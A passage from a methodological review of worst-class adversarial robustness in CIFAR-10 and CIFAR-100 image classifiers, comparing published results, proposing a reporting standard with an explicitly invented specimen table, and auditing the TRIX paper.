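| Learning-rate cuts at epochs | 100 and 150 | 100 and 105 | 100 and 150 |
| Checkpoint | Best result | Mean of the last five, three seeds | Best average on held-out images |
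| Attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | AutoAttack |

The average accuracies differ by at most 2.3 points, but the worst-class accuracies differ by up to 5.7 points. Comparing FAAL's 33.7% from Zhang and colleagues with the baseline from Lee and colleagues would give a gain of 15.4 points instead of 20.8, and ρ would fall from 1.65 to 0.85.

The models themselves must be different, because worst-class accuracy on unaltered images, which involves no attack, is 55.8% for Zhang and colleagues and 64.6% for Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used Adaptive Auto Attack instead of AutoAttack, but that can't explain this gap, which is even larger than the gap under attack. The network design is probably not the reason either, because Lee and colleagues got almost the same worst-class accuracy with TRADES on a ResNet-18 (21.3%) and a PreAct ResNet-18 (21.5%). The remaining possible causes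 are the schedule, the checkpoint and ordinary variation between training runs, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

The two papers agree much more closely on TRADES, where one reports 49.05% average and 20.7% worst-class accuracy and the other reports 49.80% and 21.3%. Close agreement on one baseline therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement on another.

Even within one paper, a new method may differ from its baseline in more than the idea the paper proposes. When Zhang and colleagues trained FAAL from scratch, they also averaged the weights from epoch 100 onwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaging alone raised TRADES's worst-class accuracy by nearly 2 points, so it may explain a small part of FAAL's lead of about 20 points over standard adversarial training.

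Lee and colleagues deal with the problem by running the older methods twice, once in each method's original set-up and once in their own. The cells give average and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | Original set-up | Lee and colleagues' set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRL | 44.68 / 25.84 | 47.62 / 26.47 |
| CFA | 50.78 / 27.62 | 48.32 / 27.04 |
| BAT | 45.89 / 17.82 | 45.94 / 17.59 |
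| WAT | 46.30 / 28.55 | 46.95 / 28.84 |
| DAFA | | 49.05 / 30.53 |

When CFA keeps its original set-up, it has the better average accuracy and DAFA has the better worst-class accuracy. In the common set-up, DAFA is better on both. Neither comparison is entirely fair. Lee and colleagues developed DAFA in the common set-up, which may not suit CFA because CFA was tuned for a longer schedule. They also ran DAFA in CFA's set-up with CFA's form of weight averaging, where it reached 50.06% average and 30.48% worst-class accuracy. That put DAFA 0.7 points behind CFA on average and 2.9 points ahead on the worst class. This comparison is probably the most informative of the three, since the set-up favours CFA, the older method.

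Balance adversarial training (BAT) is the only method in the table with a lower worst-class robust accuracy than TRADES. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, however, Sun, Xu and colleagues had reported a worst-class robust error about 10 points lower than that of standard adversarial training. Their main experiment used PGD with 20 steps. BAT stops its training attack as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, and trains on the last version that the model classified correctly and the first that it got wrong. This makes the training attack weaker, which usually helps clean accuracy and hurts robustness. Lee and colleagues' figures fit this. In BAT's own set-up, its clean accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 83.5% for TRADES, while its worst-class robust accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 20.9%.

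As with MART, a weak test attack may have hidden the problem. But Lee and colleagues trained their own models, so the attack may not be the only reason for the different result.

### Is the worst class the right target?

One can reasonably argue against aiming at the worst class at all, because its low accuracy may reflect a difficult distinction that nobody needs. On CIFAR-10, the worst class is usually cats, which are hard to tell from dogs at 32 × 32 pixels. Lee and colleagues' five-class experiment shows that this weakness depends partly on which classes the dataset includes. Merging cats and dogs into one class of pets would remove much of it without making any model safer.

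Raising worst-class accuracy reduces the number of correct answers in other classes. The table converts some published CIFAR-10 results into numbers of test images, assuming that the baseline's worst class is still the worst under the new method. The papers used different baselines and attacks, so the rows should not be read as a ranking.

| Method and baseline | Gained in the worst class | Lost in the other nine | Lost per image gained |
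| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAAL with AWP, fine-tuning standard adversarial training | 125 | 124 | 1.0 |
| DAFA, from TRADES | 92 | 167 | 1.8 |
| CFOL, from standard adversarial training | 81 | 276 | 3.4 |
| WAT, from TRADES | 84 | 344 | 4.1 |
| FRL with 5 points, fine-tuning standard adversarial training | 87 | 636 | 7.3 |
| Cost-sensitive learning, from TRADES | 75 | 907 | 12.1 |

Improving the worst class lowers average accuracy much more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues' CFOL raised worst-class accuracy from 0% to 4% under PGD, or four more images classified correctly, while the average fell from 28.2% to 25.2%, a net loss of 297 images. The weakest fifth of the classes together gained only about 25 images, so the tradeoff would be hard to defend even on grounds of fairness.

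Some errors matter far more than others. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier with 99% average accuracy that never recognises a stop sign. Recognising more speed-limit signs would not make up for that failure. Like Benz and colleagues, they consider an attacker who can choose the class.

The stop-sign example supports protecting important classes, but the worst class may not be an important one. In a road system, the weakest class might be one of two similar speed limits, and a method that raised its accuracy could make pedestrians less robust without the worst-class score showing the loss. DAFA takes the most robustness from classes that resemble the weak one, so if cyclists were weakest, pedestrians would probably lose robustness. Someone building such a system should name the critical classes beforehand, report their robust accuracies separately, and set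 a minimum for each.

Worst-class accuracy is a better target than average accuracy if there are few classes, each calls for a different response, and nobody can tell in advance which one an attacker will choose. CIFAR-10 meets the first condition and, as a benchmark, represents tasks that meet the other two. Robust accuracy on cats matters little in itself, but a method that raises it by 9 points while lowering the average by less than a point could presumably do something similar for a class that matters. This argument is much weaker for a method that loses seven or twelve correctly classified images for each one it gains.

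## What a robustness claim should have to report, and how to check one

The rules that usually apply to robustness papers don't require class-wise results. RobustBench's entry rules and the main evaluation guidelines focus on the attack. Conference checklists cover training runs and error bars, but authors can decline to provide them. In 2026, Shah and colleagues wrote that researchers still almost always report robustness as a single number.

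### What existing rules require

To enter a model on RobustBench, its designers must provide a public paper and a checkpoint, which they can share privately with the organisers, Croce and colleagues. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. Designers who don't supply a checkpoint can have a temporary entry based on their own AutoAttack run, but the leaderboard marks it as "unverified" and the organisers may remove it later. The independent result can differ considerably from the reported one. For a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, RobustBench lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack result of 53.42%.

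Each entry's file has one field each for clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, but none for classes, seeds or error bars. Saving a file of per-class results would not be a big step, because the software by Croce and colleagues already saves a separate result for each type and severity of common image corruptions such as fog.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model covering the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and then to attack their own defence as hard as they can. They argue that a claim of robustness is often impossible to test without a threat model. They also consider existing attacks with default settings insufficient, because researchers developed them against older defences.

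This is stricter than RobustBench's position, which is that AutoAttack alone gives an accurate result for most models that meet the entry rules. Carlini and colleagues wrote before AutoAttack existed, and later comparisons mostly support RobustBench for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the stricter rule still looks right for more unusual defences.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker's goal may involve particular classes, though they do not ask for class-wise accuracy. For example, the designers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Under that threat model, an average over both classes would measure the wrong thing.

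NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify the answer, and the 2026 instructions give the amount of computation needed for error bars as an example of a proper justification. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

The conference's only question about statistics in 2021 was whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, does not much object to that question but dislikes the longer rules that followed. Recht cites training a neural network for classification as an example of a stable result. That is fair for average robust accuracy, which varies by 0.1 to 0.2 points between training seeds, but worst-class robust accuracy varies by about a point.

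The *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a conference on language processing, is more specific. It covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the criterion for choosing hyperparameters, the validation result corresponding to each test result, and summary statistics such as the variance. All of these would make sense for image classifiers too.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it doesn't specify which attack to test with or require robust accuracy for each class.

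| Rules | Class-wise results | Several training runs | Error bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustBench | No | No | No |
| Carlini and colleagues' principles | No | No | No |
| NeurIPS checklist | No | Only as a basis for error bars | Yes, but authors can decline |
| NAACL checklist | No | Asks how many | Yes, or similar statistics |

### A proposed standard

The list below proposes the minimum that a paper should report when it compares training methods by their worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or a similar dataset. No conference or leaderboard uses this list.

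1. State the norm and radius, the version and implementation of AutoAttack, any changed settings, and the number of test images. "AutoAttack" alone can mean several different attacks, whose results aren't comparable.
2. Report clean and robust accuracy, both on average and for the worst class, from the same model. Otherwise the figures may not describe any real model.
3. Report the clean and robust accuracy of every class, and name the worst. Shah and colleagues found that cats were the weakest class in 76% of their CIFAR-10 models, so the worst class is not always the same. Readers can also use the full list to compute any summary they prefer. New ones keep appearing, such as the "fairness elasticity coefficient" in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*.
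4. Give the number of test images per class and a 95% interval for the worst class. The interval should come from a bootstrap that finds the worst class again in every round.
5. Train at least five models per method with different seeds, list the worst-class accuracy of each, and define any ±. Five runs per method are enough to detect a true difference of about 2.4 points four times out of five. The definition matters because, as the University of Edinburgh's *Error bars* warns students, papers report several different "standard deviations". One of them is the standard error of the mean, which for five runs is less than half the standard deviation of the results.
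6. Say how the checkpoint was chosen and on which images, and describe any validation split. Choosing the checkpoint on test images inflates the worst-class figure.
7. Retrain the closest baseline with the same network, training data, schedule, weight averaging and checkpoint rule. Published worst-class figures for the same baseline can differ by more than 5 points.
8. Run an adaptive attack if the Square Attack warning appears or the defence's design calls for one, since AutoAttack alone may then overstate robustness. Otherwise, state that no warning appeared.
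9. Publish the per-image record of every model in the main comparison. Readers can then check the class-wise figures, run a paired test, or combine the results with those of a later attack.

Some further steps are desirable, but a comparison can be useful without them. Authors can publish the weights, test a second architecture, and run older methods in their original set-ups as well as the common one. They can also draw a new validation split for each seed, report results at several settings of the new method, and name any critical classes before running the attack.

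A paper with only one training run per method can still report everything else on the list. It can claim that one model is more robust than another, but not that one training method is better.

### What to report on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, single classes have too few test images for a reliable estimate, so papers should use worst-10% robust accuracy as the main figure instead of worst-class accuracy. They should also report a second version, computed by selecting the ten classes on half of the images and measuring their accuracy on the other half, to remove the remaining selection bias. All papers should use the same fraction of classes, since the lowest 20% will usually give a higher figure than the lowest 10% for the same model.

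On ImageNet, an evaluator can fix about 25 broad categories before the attack and report robust accuracy on the worst category instead of the worst class. WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet took its classes, already arranges them in a hierarchy. The attack and scoring can stay the same, since the categories only determine how the evaluator groups the results.

If the categories are equal in size, the full validation set has 2,000 images per category, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.1 points. RobustBench's 5,000-image sample has only 200 per category, which raises the standard error to 3.5 points. The sample is large enough to find a very weak category but not to compare two similar methods.

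### What it would cost

Most of the list needs almost no extra computation, because the class-wise figures, the interval and the per-image record all come from an attack that authors already run. The main addition is training the extra seeds. The table shows the AutoAttack run times that Croce and colleagues measured on one Tesla V100 graphics card, multiplied by ten to cover five seeds for each of two methods.

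| Test set and threat model | Network | One model | Ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 11.8 hours | 118 hours (4.9 days) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 15.1 hours | 151 hours (6.3 days) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 6.6 hours | 66 hours (2.8 days) |
| ImageNet sample, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

The ten runs are independent, so five cards would finish even the slowest case in about 30 hours. The full ImageNet validation set has ten times as many images as the sample and would take about 160 hours on one card. That estimate is for a small network with 25% robust accuracy, and a larger or more robust network would take longer.

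Many papers on class-wise robustness use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per image as a WideResNet-28-10. Attacking ten ResNet-18s should therefore take about a day or less. Training them takes about as long. *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports about 2.5 hours per training seed on a single RTX A6000, or 25 hours for ten runs.

AutoAttack also takes less computation than training the model it evaluates. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes about 120 million forward and backward passes over 110 epochs of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. *Adversarial Frontiers* recorded 6,691 passes per image for AutoAttack on a highly robust model, or 67 million for the whole test set. Evaluating every training run therefore adds roughly half as much computation as the training itself.

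Evaluating five checkpoints from each run, as Lee and colleagues did, would take 590 hours instead of 118. One checkpoint fixed in advance is enough, and extra time is better spent on another seed.

### Objections

Requiring five training runs favours laboratories with more hardware. Smaller laboratories can make the comparison on a ResNet-18 and add a single large model as an illustration. They could also run the full AutoAttack on one seed and only its first two attacks on the other four. Dropping FAB and Square Attack saves roughly 70% of the computation on each image that withstands the attacks, and it hardly changes average robust accuracy on conventional robust networks. They would have to disclose this, evaluate the baseline the same way, and check on the seed that gets the full AutoAttack that worst-class accuracy hardly changes either.

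Storage is not much of an obstacle. Croce and colleagues' collection of more than 80 models took up about 24 GB on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month. A per-image record for CIFAR-10 is a text file with 10,000 short rows.

A harder problem is that researchers will tune their methods to worst-class robust accuracy once it becomes a main result, and some already do. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues followed the CFA paper and chose the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness. Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable on validation images, but doing it on test images would inflate the result.

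Leaving out worst-class accuracy would not prevent tuning, because researchers can also tune to the average. Fixing the checkpoint rule in advance prevents them from tuning through the choice of checkpoint, and reporting every class's accuracy shows which classes lost accuracy when the average or worst-class figure improved. Neither helps if a laboratory tries 30 variants on the test set and publishes the best.

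Only new test images would reveal that. Croce and colleagues also measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to score higher there too. This is reassuring about the averages, but they didn't break the result down by class. Even if they had, CIFAR-10.1 has only about 200 images per class, so it could expose only large errors in the worst class.

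Recht's complaint about growing checklists also applies to this proposal. A long list of yes-or-no questions encourages authors to tick boxes. Asking for numbers and files is better, because readers can check them.

### A specimen table

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example compares a new method with TRADES on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ threat model at 8/255. The attack is the standard version of AutoAttack, run in the original implementation on all 10,000 test images.

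| Invented results | TRADES | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and schedule | ResNet-18, 110 epochs | The same |
| Checkpoint | Epoch 110, fixed in advance, no validation split | The same |
| Training seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Average clean accuracy | 82.1 ± 0.2% | 81.6 ± 0.3% |
| Worst-class clean accuracy | 66.0 ± 1.2% | 68.4 ± 1.3% |
| Average robust accuracy | 49.2 ± 0.2% | 48.8 ± 0.2% |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 24.2 ± 1.2% | 30.9 ± 0.9% |
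| Worst-class robust accuracy in each run | 22.9, 25.6, 24.0, 23.3, 25.2 | 30.2, 31.5, 31.9, 29.7, 31.0 |
| Worst class under attack | Cat in all five runs | Cat in four runs, deer in the third |
| 95% interval over test images, first run | 20.4% to 25.6% | 27.4% to 33.1% |
| Square Attack warning | None | None |

Each ± is the standard deviation over the five runs, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest class accuracy in each run, averaged over the runs. Each class has 1,000 test images. The next table gives each class's mean robust accuracy over the five runs, in percent. A real paper would also report the clean accuracies.

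| Invented results | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 56.0 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| New method | 53.6 | 66.6 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 33.4 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 60.8 |

The new method improves worst-class robust accuracy by 6.7 points, with a 95% interval over training seeds of 5.1 to 8.2 points. Average robust accuracy falls by 0.4 points, which a reader who had set a margin of half a point would ignore. The class-wise table also shows that robust accuracy falls by about 3 points each for dogs and horses, which can't be seen from the average or worst-class figures.

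### An audit of TRIX

TRIX is a good paper to check because Medi and colleagues report more than most, including results from five training seeds. Their method trains strong classes on targeted attacks, which push an image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and weak classes on untargeted attacks, which are usually stronger. TRIX also uses DAFA's formula for class weights, so DAFA is the closest baseline.

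| Item | What the paper provides | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model and attack | Radius of 8/255, but two names for the attack | Partly |
| Clean and robust, average and worst class | All four | Yes |
| Every class | Charts for PGD at 4/255 only | No |
| Images per class and interval | Test-set sizes, no interval | Partly |
| Training seeds and ± | Five seeds, unclear ± | Partly |
| Checkpoint rule and validation split | Two different rules, no validation split | No |
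| Baselines under the same recipe | Official code, different schedules | Partly |
| Adaptive attack | Not necessary by design, but no word on the warning | Partly |
| Per-image record | Code only | No |

The table captions refer to AutoAttack, but the text refers to "adaptive AutoAttack", which could mean a different ensemble that Lee and colleagues used. The bibliography doesn't settle which attack was used, because the main text's reference for the adaptive attack has the title of the original AutoAttack paper, and the appendix cites a third paper. Readers therefore can't safely compare these results with those of other papers.

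The checkpoint rule is also unclear. Medi and colleagues say they average the last five epochs of each of the five runs, 25 models in all, but the appendix also says they report the highest worst-class robust accuracy among the final checkpoints. Choosing the best of five could raise that figure by more than a percentage point. The main text says training lasted 110 epochs and the appendix says 150, while CFA and BAT follow a 200-epoch schedule and WAT a shorter one.

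NeurIPS asks whether error bars are "suitably and correctly defined", and Medi and colleagues answered yes because they include the mean and standard deviation. They don't say whether the standard deviation is over five seeds or 25 models. On CIFAR-100, WAT's worst-class robust accuracy is 1.96 ± 0.12%. Each class accuracy on CIFAR-100 is a whole percentage, and whole numbers with a mean of 1.96 have a standard deviation of at least 0.19, so the 0.12 can't be the standard deviation of 25 single results.

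The CIFAR-100 means have a bigger problem. An average of 25 whole percentages must be a multiple of 0.04, but only one of the 16 worst-class means in the ResNet-18 table (eight clean and eight robust) is. TRIX's 2.89% and DAFA's 2.41% are not. Either the number of models or test images differs from the description, or the table contains errors. In any case, TRIX's lead of 0.48 points over DAFA corresponds to about half of one test image.

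The summary score ρ also needs care, because the appendix repeats the sign error from the DAFA paper, and the error seems to have affected at least one result. On STL-10, WAT has lower average and worst-class robust accuracy than TRADES, yet its reported ρ is 0.00, while Li and Liu's definition gives −0.21.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. The table compares worst-class robust accuracy for TRIX and DAFA, and the p-values come from Welch's test, assuming each ± is the standard deviation across five seeds.

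| Network | DAFA | TRIX | Lead | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 30.20 ± 1.13% | 32.65 ± 1.07% | 2.45 points | 0.008 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 30.33 ± 0.90% | 30.98 ± 1.14% | 0.65 points | 0.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 33.19 ± 1.39% | 34.56 ± 1.32% | 1.37 points | 0.15 |

TRIX's lead over DAFA is clear on only one of the three networks, and it shrinks there when both methods use stronger data augmentation. The lead is 0.7 points with AutoAugment, 0.4 with Cutout and 0.5 with Mixup, which are three ways of altering the training images. Medi and colleagues write that TRIX benefits most from augmentation, but its worst-class accuracy is slightly lower with each of the three than without it, while DAFA's rises by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

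Their ablation, which uses PGD, suggests that most of the gain in worst-class accuracy comes from the weights and attack sizes taken from DAFA. Without them, mixing the two kinds of attack raises worst-class accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%. Adding them raises it to 38.9%, compared with 36.5% for DAFA itself.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Medi and colleagues sensibly report accuracy on the lowest-scoring 20% of classes, which pools 2,000 images. TRIX leads DAFA by 0.8 points on one network and 0.2 on the other. With three seeds per method, neither lead is statistically significant.

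The evidence supports the claim that TRIX protects the worst CIFAR-10 class much better than TRADES does. Worst-class robust accuracy is 7.6 to 10.5 points higher on the three networks, far more than the unclear checkpoint rule could explain, and average robust accuracy either rises or falls by less than a point. An advantage over DAFA is plausible but not established, and the CIFAR-100 results support no conclusion about the worst class. Retraining five ResNet-18 models with each method and publishing their per-image records would take about a day of training on one card, and would probably settle whether TRIX improves on DAFA for that network.
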